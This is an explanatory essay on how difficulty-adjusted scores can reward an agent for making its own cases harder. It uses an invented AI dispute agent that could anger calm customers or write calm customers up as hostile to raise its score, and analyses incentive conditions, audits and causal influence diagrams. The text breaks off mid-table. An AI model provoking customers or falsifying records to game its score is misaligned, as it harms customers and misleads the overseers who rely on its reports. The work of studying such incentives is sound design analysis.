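# Manufactured difficulty: when a difficulty-adjusted score rewards an agent for making its cases harder

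## Scores that give credit for hard cases

A difficulty-adjusted score gives more credit for the same result when the case counts as harder. Health regulators use such scores to compare hospitals whose patients are not equally ill, and AI developers use them to train models and to rank finished ones. But an agent that can influence how hard its cases are, or how hard they appear to the scorer, may score higher by causing trouble and then dealing with it than by letting things go smoothly. Manufactured difficulty is difficulty that the scored agent causes, or causes someone to record, and then gets credit for.

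An agent here is anything that chooses actions and receives a score for the results, such as a person, a company, or a program that answers customers' complaints. Its policy is the rule, learned or fixed, that it uses to choose actions. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the score is called the reward. The system makes many attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that earned high rewards.

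### Why anyone adjusts

The raw success rate, the share of cases that end well, is the obvious measure of performance, but it depends on the cases as much as on the agent. *ECom-Bench* (2025) tested a customer-support agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o on 20 tasks, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 58.3% of the time when the customer was calm, patient and clear, but 40.0% of the time on the same tasks when the customer was angry, impatient and vague. A manager who saw only these two rates, listed under different names, would wrongly conclude that one agent was better than the other.

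The raw success rate can also put a strong agent below a weaker one. *CWE-bench* (2026) placed current AI agents and 250 software-security tasks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. On a task of median difficulty, the fitted model predicts a success rate of 77% for the best tier of agents and 61% for the middle tier. But 66 of the tasks are so hard that even the strongest agent should fail more than half the time. If the strongest agent were given only those 66 tasks and a middle-tier agent were given tasks of median difficulty, the strongest agent would have the lower raw rate.

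Agents that can choose their cases can easily benefit from this by avoiding the hard ones. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* that AI agents facing uncooperative customers handed the task over to a human far too often. Nothing suggests that those agents were protecting a score, but a company that left such transfers out of its success rate would be rewarding agents for them.

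Developers have made a similar complaint about training. *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) objects to giving every correct answer a reward of 1, since hard problems take far more reasoning than trivial ones. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) warns that a model trained with uniform rewards may get worse at complex problems.

### Four forms of adjustment

Several adjustments start from an expected outcome, the result that a reference group achieves on cases of a given difficulty. The scorer can look up the group's success rate in each category of case, or fit a statistical model. A standard one, which *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies to AI agents, needs just one number for each agent's capability (θ) and one for each task's difficulty (β):

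$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

When capability θ equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and it approaches 100% as θ rises further above the difficulty. If the scorer replaces θ with the reference group's capability, the formula gives the expected outcome for any task whose difficulty the scorer has estimated. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses models of this family to compare agents across benchmarks.

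The residual score is the agent's outcome minus the expected outcome. An agent that does exactly as well as the reference group gets zero. The ratio form divides the agent's outcome by the expected one, so average performance is 1.

A difficulty weight multiplies each result by a number that grows with the difficulty of the case, without using a reference group. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) weights its tasks by a blend of the number of agents (40%), steps (35%) and agent types (25%) involved. Training methods tend to base the weight on the model's own record instead. GRPO-LEAD makes larger updates for correct answers to questions that the model usually gets wrong, and *Harder Is Better* (2026) gives more weight to questions on which the model's average reward is lower.

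A gain score subtracts an earlier result from a later one, for the same agent or in the same situation. For example, a school uses a gain score when it credits teachers with the rise in their pupils' marks between autumn and summer. The earlier result serves as a difficulty rating, because a low start leaves more room to improve.

All these scores use a recorded difficulty, which may differ from how hard the case really is. *DARE* (2026) defines the difficulty of a software-repair task as the share of AI agents that failed it. Tasks that are hard for one group of agents tend to be hard for others (correlations of 0.81 to 0.92), so this share reflects something about the tasks, but its level depends on which agents took part. The β in the formula above has a similar limitation, since it can reflect noise or an overly strict grader as well as real difficulty.

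### The dispute agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to settle disputes with its customers, and compares it with a reference group of human staff. The figures are invented:

| Share of disputes settled | Calm customers | Angry customers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 90% | 50% |
| Agent | 92% | 75% |

The agent is slightly better than the staff with calm customers and far better with angry ones. It can also make a calm customer angry by stalling or replying curtly. If the company records the customer's mood only afterwards, it counts the case as hard, and the agent's residual averages 25 points instead of 2, even though the customer's chance of a settlement has dropped from 92% to 75%. If the company had used pre-decision difficulty, meaning the difficulty of the case before the agent has acted, it would have recorded the same customer as calm.

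In at least one test environment, an agent could make customers angry by dawdling. Shim and colleagues built a simulated customer whose temper depends on the agent's conduct. The customer may lose patience when the agent admits that it cannot do something, or when the customer has supplied everything necessary and still has no result. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the customer stays cynical for the rest of the conversation. Agents did do worse with difficult customers. However, the evaluation scored whether the company's database ended up in the correct state and gave no extra credit for difficult customers, so agents had no reason to provoke them.

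The 40-point gap between calm and angry customers in the reference group is much larger than anything *ECom-Bench* measured for anger alone. There, changing only the customer's mood from calm to angry lowered the agent's score from 58.3% to 55.0%, a difference of less than one task out of 20. Impatience and vagueness lowered the score more. Simulated customers are also poor stand-ins for real ones in how they express emotion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) shows a simulated customer fretting about being cursed with bad luck over a luggage exchange that a human customer requested plainly. The reference-group example is useful for working out incentives, but it does not estimate how customers behave.

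Provoking customers for credit would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score through behaviour the designer did not want. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) uses a narrower definition, high reward without completing the intended task, as when a coding agent finds the published fix in its environment instead of working one out. That would exclude the dispute agent, which does reach a settlement with the angry customer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking more broadly, as an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, and separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints. Provocation belongs mostly with the flawed rewards, because every step of it is valid under the scoring rules. The difficulty-adjusted score also meets the formal test that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes from Skalse and colleagues, by which a reward function is hackable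 if optimising it can lower the true reward. For a company that wants its disputes settled, the true reward is close to the plain settlement rate.

A score that rewards provocation gives an agent that can provoke people an incentive to do so, even if it never does. Whether the agent has learned to follow that incentive depends on its training, during which it may never have discovered the trick. Whether it provokes people has to be observed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that five recent models hacked rewards in text games, and that hack rates mostly rose as the games got harder. This is good evidence that models exploit scores, but it isn't evidence that they make their own tasks harder to do so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also distinguishes exploits that a model learns during training from unintended behaviour in deployment, which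 may or may not have come from those exploits.

### Firefighters who set fires

The closest human analogue is a firefighter who starts a fire and then helps put it out. In 2026, authorities in eastern Pennsylvania arrested a volunteer firefighter. According to court documents cited in ABC Audio's *Volunteer firefighter arrested for allegedly setting fires* (2026), he admitted to setting three fires and had returned to two of the scenes with his own fire company. He had not entered a plea.

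Nobody knows how common firefighter arson is. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Firefighter Arson* (2003) found that none of the three national sources of arson data tracked fires set by firefighters. Such a database would be hard to build, because a case could enter it only after a confession or a verdict. The San Francisco Standard's *After killing a woman, he found redemption in firefighting* (2024) reported that national authorities still did not track cases. The National Volunteer Fire Council's *Firefighter Arson* infers from media reports that there are probably over 100 arrests a year among more than a million US firefighters, or roughly one in ten thousand, and not every arrest leads to a conviction. Better figures exist for New South Wales, where police investigated some 1,500 suspicious fires between 2001 and 2004 and charged 50 people. Eleven of them were volunteer firefighters,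 from a service of 69,000, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Firefighter arson* (2005).

An FBI study summarised by the U.S. Fire Administration covered 25 cases in which 75 firefighters had set 182 fires. The main motive was excitement, especially among young recruits eager to use their training and look like heroes. A firefighter in North Carolina would set fire to an occupied house and then come back to rescue the family. In Tennessee, a former volunteer who wanted his place back planned with six others to burn a vacant house so that he could report the fire and win over the chief, but he died inside the house. Edward Nordskog, a retired arson detective who has studied at least 200 cases, told The San Francisco Standard that boredom is also a motive, because the average US firefighter sees only a handful of structure fires a year.

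Firefighters may also set fires for money. The U.S. Fire Administration lists overtime and pay per call-out among the incentives, and mentions a temporary firefighter in Arizona who was charged over one of the largest wildfires on record and stood to earn a reported $8 an hour. The best-documented scheme comes from Sicily, where volunteers were paid only when they went out on a call, at 10 euros an hour according to the Associated Press. The fire service's command tipped off the police that one squad was going out far more often than the rest, with 120 call-outs against another squad's 40. According to the Polizia di Stato's *Operazione "Efesto"* (2017), the squad's members phoned in false reports, had friends and relatives do the same, and set fire to rubbish containers and open land. Larger fires gave them more hours of work. These are police accusations against 15 suspects, but the police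 say nearly all of them admitted their part under questioning.

Some firefighters do get paid for fires, but no formula compares their performance with what an average crew would have achieved on the same fire. The Sicilian volunteers earned money for the hours they worked, whatever the outcome. Most of the other motives, such as boredom, involve no score, so changing a formula would not remove them. The analogy still holds in that a person can create an emergency and get credit for the response, as long as those who give the credit do not know where the emergency came from.

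### Three routes to manufactured difficulty

An agent can make the situation worse, as when a firefighter sets fire to a house or a dispute agent angers a customer. The difficulty is then real, so an auditor who checks whether the customer was angry will find that he was, but the file won't show that the agent caused it.

An agent can also make a case look worse on the record without changing the case itself. If the dispute agent writes its own case notes, and the scorer takes the difficulty rating from them, the agent can raise the rating by describing a mildly annoyed customer as hostile. Hospitals can get a similar effect by adding diagnoses to a patient's file. The false calls in Sicily worked in much the same way, although they inflated the number of call-outs instead of a difficulty rating. Some reported stray animals, which required no water and could have wandered off before anyone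 came to check. An independent reviewer can detect this kind of inflation, but would only confirm the anger of a customer whom the agent had provoked.

Finally, an agent can perform badly at first. Under a gain score, a poor start lowers the baseline and makes the later improvement larger, so a dispute agent scored on the change in a customer's mood can raise its score by opening with a useless reply. The training weights in GRPO-LEAD and *Harder Is Better* are less vulnerable to this than they look, even though a question counts for more when the model fails it more often. In GRPO-LEAD, the weight changes the size of the training update, but among answers to the same question, the correct ones still push the policy towards being correct. A low baseline helps an agent only when it gains more from the later success than it loses from the early failure.

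## When making a case harder raises the score

Making a case harder lowers the agent's chance of success, which reduces its expected difficulty-adjusted score, but it also increases the adjustment for difficulty, which raises the score. An agent optimized only for its score has an incentive to make the case harder whenever the second effect is larger.

### The conditions

Write *a(d)* for the agent's success rate on cases of difficulty *d*, and *e(d)* for the expected outcome. Raising the difficulty from *d₀* to *d₁* increases the residual score if *a(d₁) − e(d₁)* is larger than *a(d₀) − e(d₀)*, which rearranges to:

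$$e(d_0) - e(d_1) > a(d_0) - a(d_1)$$

Making a case harder raises the agent's residual when it lowers the expected outcome by more than the agent's own outcome. In the dispute example, anger lowers the expected settlement rate by 40 points and the agent's own rate by 17, so provoking a calm customer raises the agent's residual by 23 points.

The ratio form compares proportions instead:

$$\frac{a(d_1)}{a(d_0)} > \frac{e(d_1)}{e(d_0)}$$

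The agent keeps 82% of its success rate when the customer is angry and the reference group keeps only 56%, so provoking customers raises the agent's score here too. With a difficulty weight *w(d)*, provoking raises the score when *w(d₁)a(d₁) > w(d₀)a(d₀)*. If angry customers count double, provoking them raises the score of any agent that keeps more than half of its success rate.

| | Settled | Residual | Ratio | Weights of 1 and 2 |
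|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, calm customer | 92% | +0.02 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Agent, provoked customer | 75% | +0.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Average employee, calm customer | 90% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Average employee, provoked customer | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An employee who does exactly as well as the reference group gains nothing from provoking customers when scored by the residual or the ratio. When scored by the weights, the same employee gains a little, while the company loses 40 settlements in every hundred.

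The company could give angry customers less weight. If they count for less than 1.8 times as much as calm ones, the average employee no longer gains by provoking customers. But 1.8 is also the weight at which that employee becomes willing to take an angry customer instead of a calm one, so any weight high enough to make employees want hard cases also makes them want to create some. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which designs payments to motivate effort on tasks, allows larger bonuses for harder tasks. It avoids this problem by treating difficulty as a fixed property of the task.

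Under a gain score, a worse start pays unless it costs at least as much at the end.

### Who gains most

Making an easy case hard raises an agent's residual by its lead over the reference group on hard cases minus its lead on easy ones. The incentive is therefore strongest for agents that are unusually good at hard cases specifically. An agent that settles 99% of disputes with calm customers and 59% with angry ones is nine points ahead of the staff on both, so it gains nothing by provoking a calm customer. An agent that settles 70% with calm customers and 45% with angry ones is worse than the staff at both, but provoking a calm customer improves its residual from −0.20 to −0.05.

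Strong agents are still the most likely to have this incentive, because easy cases leave them little room to stand out. Nobody can beat a 90% settlement rate by more than ten points. The logistic formula for capability and difficulty gives the same pattern. Suppose the reference group's capability is 0 and the agent's is 2:

| Difficulty | Reference group succeeds | Agent succeeds | Residual | Ratio |
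|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.46 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 0.10 | 6.63 |

The residual peaks when the difficulty is halfway between the two capabilities. Making cases harder raises the residual up to that point and lowers it beyond. The ratio has no peak, so the agent gets its best scores on cases it almost always fails.

Each of these ratios covers one kind of case. Scorers often add up all of an agent's results and divide by the total expected, which changes who benefits. Hospital regulators do this with the standardised mortality ratio, the number of deaths at a hospital divided by the number expected for its patients, so a lower ratio is better. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) shows that moving patients between risk groups can change this ratio even when the hospital performs exactly as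 expected in both groups.

In their example, two hospitals match the expected death rates of 10% and 20% in two groups of patients, and differ only in a third group, where one does worse than expected and the other better. If 20 patients move from the 10% group to the 20% group, the worse hospital's ratio improves from 1.09 to 1.05 and the better hospital's worsens from 0.91 to 0.95. Both ratios move closer to 1 because the extra deaths add equally to the observed and expected totals.

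The effect is reversed when the score counts successes instead of deaths. Suppose an agent settles 90 of 100 disputes with calm customers, as expected, and 60 of 100 warranty disputes, where the reference group would settle 50. Its ratio of actual to expected settlements is 150/140, or 1.07. If it provokes all the calm customers and then settles 50 of their disputes, as expected for angry customers, its ratio rises to 110/100, or 1.10. Provoking customers raises its score even though it is no better than average with either calm or angry ones. If the company had divided failures by expected failures instead, the same conduct would have worsened the agent's ratio from 0.83 to 0.90.

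### Costs and detection

Provoking a customer takes time, and the company may notice. Let *c* be what provoking costs the agent in points of its score, and *p* the chance that an audit catches it. If the company gives a score of zero to any case where it catches the agent, provoking still pays when:

$$(1-p) \times 0.25 - c > 0.02$$

If the agent loses nothing by provoking a customer unless it is caught, audits would have to catch 92% of provocations to deter it. If it loses 0.05 points each time it provokes one, they would still have to catch 72%. Cancelling the credit is a weak deterrent because an honest agent earns so little from calm customers. If the company instead deducts a full point whenever it catches the agent, catching about 18% of provocations is enough, even when provoking has no other downside.

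Even 18% may be hard to reach, because the auditor has to judge whether a curt reply made the customer angry or he was about to lose his temper anyway.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024) models a related choice. Applicants can improve their qualifications or fake them, and those caught faking are never accepted. Nobody fakes above a certain detection probability, and below it only applicants in a middle range of initial qualifications do. How much auditing the dispute agent needs also depends on how much it stands to gain. A company can therefore concentrate its audits on agents whose residuals are much higher with angry customers than with calm ones, although some of those agents will just be good at calming people down.

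### Errors in the expected outcome

The residual removes an average employee's incentive to provoke customers only if the company's expected outcomes are correct. Suppose the company estimates that the reference group settles 40% of disputes with angry customers, when the true figure is 50%. The average employee then scores 0 with a calm customer and +0.10 with a provoked one. The error adds 0.10 to every employee's gain from provoking a customer.

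For the residual, only the gap between the two expected rates matters. If the company underestimates both rates by ten points, the average employee has no reason to provoke anyone under the residual. Under the ratio they do, because provoking someone raises their score from 0.90/0.80, or 1.13, to 0.50/0.40, or 1.25.

The gap is probably often wrong when agents can cause the difficulty themselves. The company estimated its 50% from customers who were already angry when they got in touch, perhaps because the company had let them down twice before. A provoked customer may have an ordinary complaint and calm down as soon as the agent starts cooperating. If an average employee can settle 70% of disputes with provoked customers, the residual is +0.20, even if the employee isn't good at hard cases. The company loses, because the employee would have settled 90% of those disputes without provoking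 the customers.

Medical statisticians call a version of this mistake the constant risk fallacy, the assumption that a risk factor means the same thing in every hospital. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes British work by Mohammed and colleagues, who found that the way patients' other illnesses and type of admission related to mortality varied between hospitals. Differences in how hospitals code and admit patients could explain this, even if the quality of care were the same.

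Wrong expected rates can also put agents in the wrong order. In another example by Roessler and colleagues, two hospitals have the same 10% death rate in one group of patients, but one hospital does better with a second group. If the scorer sets the expected death rate for the first group above 14%, the worse hospital gets the better rating because more of its patients are in that group.

The agent's own results may also be part of the reference data. If the agent and the original staff each supply half of the cases behind the expected rates, those rates become 91% and 62.5%, and provoking gains the agent 11.5 points instead of 23. This weakens the incentive, but it also makes it harder to see how good the agent is. Roessler and colleagues show that a hospital's ratio approaches 1 as its own patients make up more of the data, regardless of how well it treats them.

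### Hackable proxies

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when a proxy can mislead. Let *J₁(π)* and *J₂(π)* be the average total reward that a policy *π* earns under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies *π* and *π′* such that:

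$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The residual and the settlement rate are a hackable pair of reward functions, because provoking a calm customer raises the residual and lowers the settlement rate.

The average employee's residual is zero whether or not they provoke customers, and the definition does not count a tie as a reversal. But a slightly better record with angry customers is enough to make provoking score higher. An employee who settles 51% of disputes with angry customers instead of 50% scores +0.01 by provoking and 0 by not provoking, even though provoking lowers their settlement rate from 90% to 51%.

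Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Otherwise, a small change in behaviour can break a tie in the wrong direction. Restricting the set to policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because the theorem still applies.

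They found that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this theorem, which fails when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, so if the dispute agent can only choose between provoking and not provoking, any score that distinguishes the two must rank them either in the same order as the settlement rate or in the opposite order.

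Nearly every practical score is hackable by this standard, whether or not it adjusts for difficulty. The conditions under which making a case harder raises the score are more informative, because they show which policy reverses the ranking and how much an agent gains from it. Skalse and colleagues say their own definition is arguably too strict, and stress that hacking is far from guaranteed when a proxy is hackable.

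Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the definition too restrictive. They start from a base policy, such as the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

The residual easily passes their test for a proxy. If the human staff are the base policy and four customers in five arrive calm, the case-by-case correlation between the residual and the outcome is about 0.91. The staff settle 82% of disputes. An agent that provokes every calm customer settles 75%, so by this definition it is reward hacking. If only half the customers arrive calm, the staff settle 70% and the same agent is not reward hacking, although it would have settled about 84% if it had left the calm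 customers alone. A strong agent can do a lot of damage before its results fall below those of weaker staff, so the agent's own behaviour without provocation makes a better base policy here.

### Putting less weight on what agents can manipulate

A company that knows all this might still want to adjust for difficulty, since some customers really are angry from the start. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) found that when people can inflate data, such as test scores or the text of a website, a decision-maker should give it less weight than its predictive value suggests.

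In terms of difficulty, let *η* be how hard a case would have been without the agent's interference, and *x* the recorded difficulty. The scorer grants an allowance of *βx + β₀* and wants it to match *η* as closely as possible, measured by the average squared error. Agents respond to the weight *β* by inflating the record:

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here *γ* is the agent's gaming ability and *m* is how easily anyone can manipulate the record. A larger weight gives the agent more reason to inflate the recorded difficulty, which then reflects more gaming and contains less information about the case.

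Frankel and Kartik give an example in which *m* is 1 and gaming ability varies as much as natural difficulty, without being correlated with it. The errors below follow from their formula, on a scale where ignoring the recorded difficulty altogether gives an error of 1:

| How the scorer chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fits it to data from before agents had a reason to inflate | 1 | 1.00 |
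| Refits it to new data until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chooses the best weight in advance and keeps it | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The first scorer does no better than one who ignores difficulty, even after correcting for the average amount of inflation. Refitting removes most of the error. Lowering the weight further, to 0.59, cuts the remaining error by about 9%.

Their main result is that the best weight is always positive but lower than any positive weight at which refitting would settle. At 0.68 the scorer already makes the best use of the available data, so a slightly lower weight loses almost no accuracy. But it immediately reduces inflation and makes the data more informative. The gain is roughly proportional to the size of the change and the loss to its square, so a small reduction always helps.

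The scorer has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though agents then inflate less and a regression on the new data would give 0.74. If the scorer switches to 0.74, agents inflate more again and the advantage is lost. Frankel and Kartik expect this to be especially hard for competing decision-makers, because a single college that gave less weight to test scores would mostly put itself at a disadvantage.

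Lowering the weight may not stop the dispute agent. If the company multiplied its 40-point allowance for anger by 0.59, the allowance would be about 24 points, still more than the 17 points the agent loses by provoking a customer. To stop the agent, the company would have to cut the allowance to 17 points or less. At 17 points, an average employee assigned a customer who was angry from the start would score −0.23, through no fault of their own. In Frankel and Kartik's model, every reduction in the weight reduces manipulation a little, but the dispute agent either provokes a customer or doesn't, so it stops only when the weight falls below a threshold.

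Frankel and Kartik's scorer also cares only about accuracy. In their main model, information is lost because some agents inflate more than others. If all of them inflated by the same amount, the scorer could subtract it, but a company's customers would still all be provoked. Frankel and Kartik note that a decision-maker who also minds the losses from manipulation should lower the weight further. The result can reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability or wants people to raise the number, as when studying for a test teaches something useful. A company, however, has little reason to want angrier customers.

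*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) applies a similar approach to rules that use several features, and lists report cards for hospitals and doctors as possible applications. Frankel and Kartik cite a field experiment that demonstrated the value of the paper's method. They also suggest cutting the weight most for the features that are easiest to manipulate. For the dispute agent, that would mean relying less on the customer's recorded mood and more on facts the agent cannot change, such as the sum in dispute or the customer's mood before the agent's first reply.

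## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

To score an agent on facts it cannot change, a company has to identify those facts. One way is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of what the agent decides, what the decision affects and how those effects reach the score. If the diagram is correct, the company can use it to rule out some incentives without measuring settlement rates.

### Nodes and arrows

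A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is what the agent maximises, in this case its score. The remaining variables, such as a customer's mood, are chance nodes. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

In a causal diagram, effects travel only in the direction of the arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which can prompt a call from the security company. Setting off the alarm by hand might therefore prompt a call, but it would not cause a burglary.

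An arrow into a decision node shows information available to the agent when it decides. The same paper describes a system that recommends a calorie intake to make its user fitter. The system has the user's step count but no measure of how much the user actually exercises, so the diagram has an arrow from the step count to the decision and none from exercise to the decision.

The diagram contains no numbers. Calculating a score requires specifying the probabilities at each chance node and a policy for the decision node. Many sets of numbers fit the same diagram, and anything that follows from the arrows alone is true for all of them.

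### Incentives to influence a variable

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible from a user. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. An emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The designers want the clicks without the manipulation, so they need to know whether the system gains anything by changing opinions.

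Everitt and colleagues call this kind of gain an instrumental control incentive. Take a decision *D*, a variable *X* and a total utility *U*. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy *π\**, there is some alternative decision *d* such that:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

The right-hand side is the average utility under the optimal policy, given what the agent knows when it decides (**pa**ᴰ). The left-hand side is the same average, except that *X* takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen *d*. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through *X*, and the second affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive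 on *X* if the first copy affects its utility.

The graphical test is much simpler. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, and only if, a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point the same way) runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. "Allows" means that at least some set of numbers for the diagram would produce the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a path is sufficient by letting each variable on it copy the one before, so that the agent's choice of 0 or 1 becomes its utility. Real variables rarely behave like that, so a path is a reason to check the numbers but doesn't prove that there is an incentive.

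Removing any one arrow breaks a path. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper shows this with a question-answering system that earns a reward for correct answers. If the system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true, so the system can gain by influencing the world instead of forecasting it. Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin to decide whether people read the answer. If they read it, the system gets a reward of zero, so the state of the world has no effect on the reward. If nobody reads it, the system is rewarded for being right, but its answer has no effect on the world. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, an example of what researchers now call a path-specific objective.

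### The dispute agent's two paths

For the dispute agent, the decision node is its first reply, which can be helpful or curt, and the utility node is its residual score. If the company records the customer's mood after the reply, two paths lead from the reply to the score:

- first reply → anger → actual outcome → score
- first reply → anger → recorded difficulty → expected outcome → score

The customer's mood on arrival also affects his later anger. The diagram has an arrow from this mood to the decision because the agent can read his complaint before replying.

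Any score that counts settlements has the path through the actual outcome, which rewards the agent for calming the customer. Adjusting for difficulty adds the path through the expected outcome, which rewards the agent for provoking him.

The two copies of the decision make it possible to separate these effects. For a customer who arrives calm, the invented settlement rates used earlier give:

| What a curt reply affects | Actual outcome | Expected outcome | Residual |
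|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome (same as a helpful reply) | 92% | 90% | +0.02 |
| Only the actual outcome | 75% | 90% | −0.15 |
| Only the expected outcome | 92% | 50% | +0.42 |
| Both | 75% | 50% | +0.25 |

The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the customer's anger. Its best policy is to reply curtly, which scores +0.25, but it would score only +0.02 if the customer stayed as calm as he would after a helpful reply. The agent would also have an instrumental control incentive on anger if the company counted settlements instead. Its best policy would then be to reply helpfully and settle 92% of disputes, and an angry customer would lower that to 75%. The difficulty-adjusted score therefore rewards provoking the customer, while the settlement count rewards soothing him. The diagram doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does the definition, which only requires that two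 averages differ.

Checking the expected outcome is more useful than checking the customer's anger. When the company only counts settlements, no arrow connects the expected outcome to the score, so the agent cannot have an incentive to influence the expected outcome. Adjusting for difficulty adds that arrow. The customer's anger has a path to the score in both cases, so a company that checked only anger might conclude that the adjustment had changed nothing.

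The two effects can also cancel out. The agent in the previous section that settled 99% of disputes with calm customers and 59% with angry ones scored +0.09 with both groups. It has no instrumental control incentive on anger, even though both paths are still in the diagram. It does have one on the expected outcome, because lowering the expected outcome alone would raise its score to +0.49. It would therefore have a reason to lower the expected outcome if it found a way to do so without angering anyone, such as editing the case notes.

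Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. Given numbers, a related test can show which effect the agent is after. It uses a definition of intent from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and from Ward and colleagues, which Carey (2024) discusses in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. An agent intends to influence a variable if a worse policy would have done at least as well as the chosen one, had the variable been certain to turn out as it does under the chosen policy. If the expected outcome were going to be 50% anyway, a helpful reply would score +0.42, which beats the +0.25 from provoking. So the agent provokes customers in order to lower the expected outcome. If the settlement rate were going to be 75% anyway, a helpful reply would score −0.15, which is worse than provoking. So the agent does not intend to lose settlements,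 and losing them lowers its score. The numbers in this test have to represent what the agent believes, so the test is hard to apply to an AI system whose beliefs are unknown.

### Redrawing the diagram

Suppose the company records the customer's mood before the agent's first reply. The arrow into the recorded difficulty now starts at the customer's mood on arrival, which the reply cannot affect. The path through the expected outcome has gone, and only one is left:

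- first reply → anger → actual outcome → score

The expected outcome stays at 90% whatever the agent does, so a curt reply lowers the residual from +0.02 to −0.15.

This result holds even if the company's expected outcomes are wrong. If the company underestimates how often its staff settle with angry customers, the error distorts the scores of employees who happen to get many angry customers, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to make a calm customer angry.

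The agent would still score higher if a calm customer's file described him as angry. Under the definition in Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper, this is an intervention incentive, because an agent has one on anything it would benefit from controlling, even if it has no way to control it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They added the requirement that the agent's decision can affect the variable, which the 2021 definition keeps. This makes the newer definition better for predicting behaviour, but the older one is still useful for listing what to protect in case the agent has more influence than the diagram shows.

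If the company takes the customer's mood on arrival from the agent's own case notes, the diagram needs another arrow:

- what the agent writes → recorded difficulty → expected outcome → score

This path bypasses the customer's anger, so the agent gains without losing settlements. Describing a calm customer as angry raises the residual to +0.42, compared with +0.25 for provoking him. The customer is no worse off, but the company can no longer trust its records, and agents who keep honest notes look worse by comparison. Using the customer's mood on arrival therefore removes the incentive only if someone else records it and the agent cannot alter the record later.

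Even then, the company has to watch for other variables that lead to the same conduct. If it stops using mood and rates difficulty by conversation length instead, the agent gains by dragging conversations out, which will probably also anger customers. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if an incentive on another variable leads to the same decisions.

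### Adjusting for something the agent has changed

Statisticians call this problem post-treatment bias. It arises when a researcher estimates the effect of a treatment while adjusting for a variable that the treatment has changed. Economists call such a variable a bad control. In the dispute example, the treatment is a curt reply and the bad control is the customer's anger.

Suppose a company takes 200 customers who all arrive calm and randomly assigns half of them to get a helpful first reply and half to get a curt one. In these invented figures, both groups contain the same mix of temperaments:

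| Customers in each group | Settled after a helpful reply | Settled after a curt reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 who get angry either way | 6 | 6 |
| 40 who get angry only if the reply is curt | 32 | 24 |
| 40 who stay calm either way | 36 | 36 |
| All 100 | 74 | 66 |

Curt replies make no type of customer easier to settle with, and they cost the company eight settlements. But an analyst who adjusts for mood compares calm customers with calm ones and angry customers with angry ones:

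| Mood after the reply | Helpful reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 68 of 80 (85%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Angry | 6 of 20 (30%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

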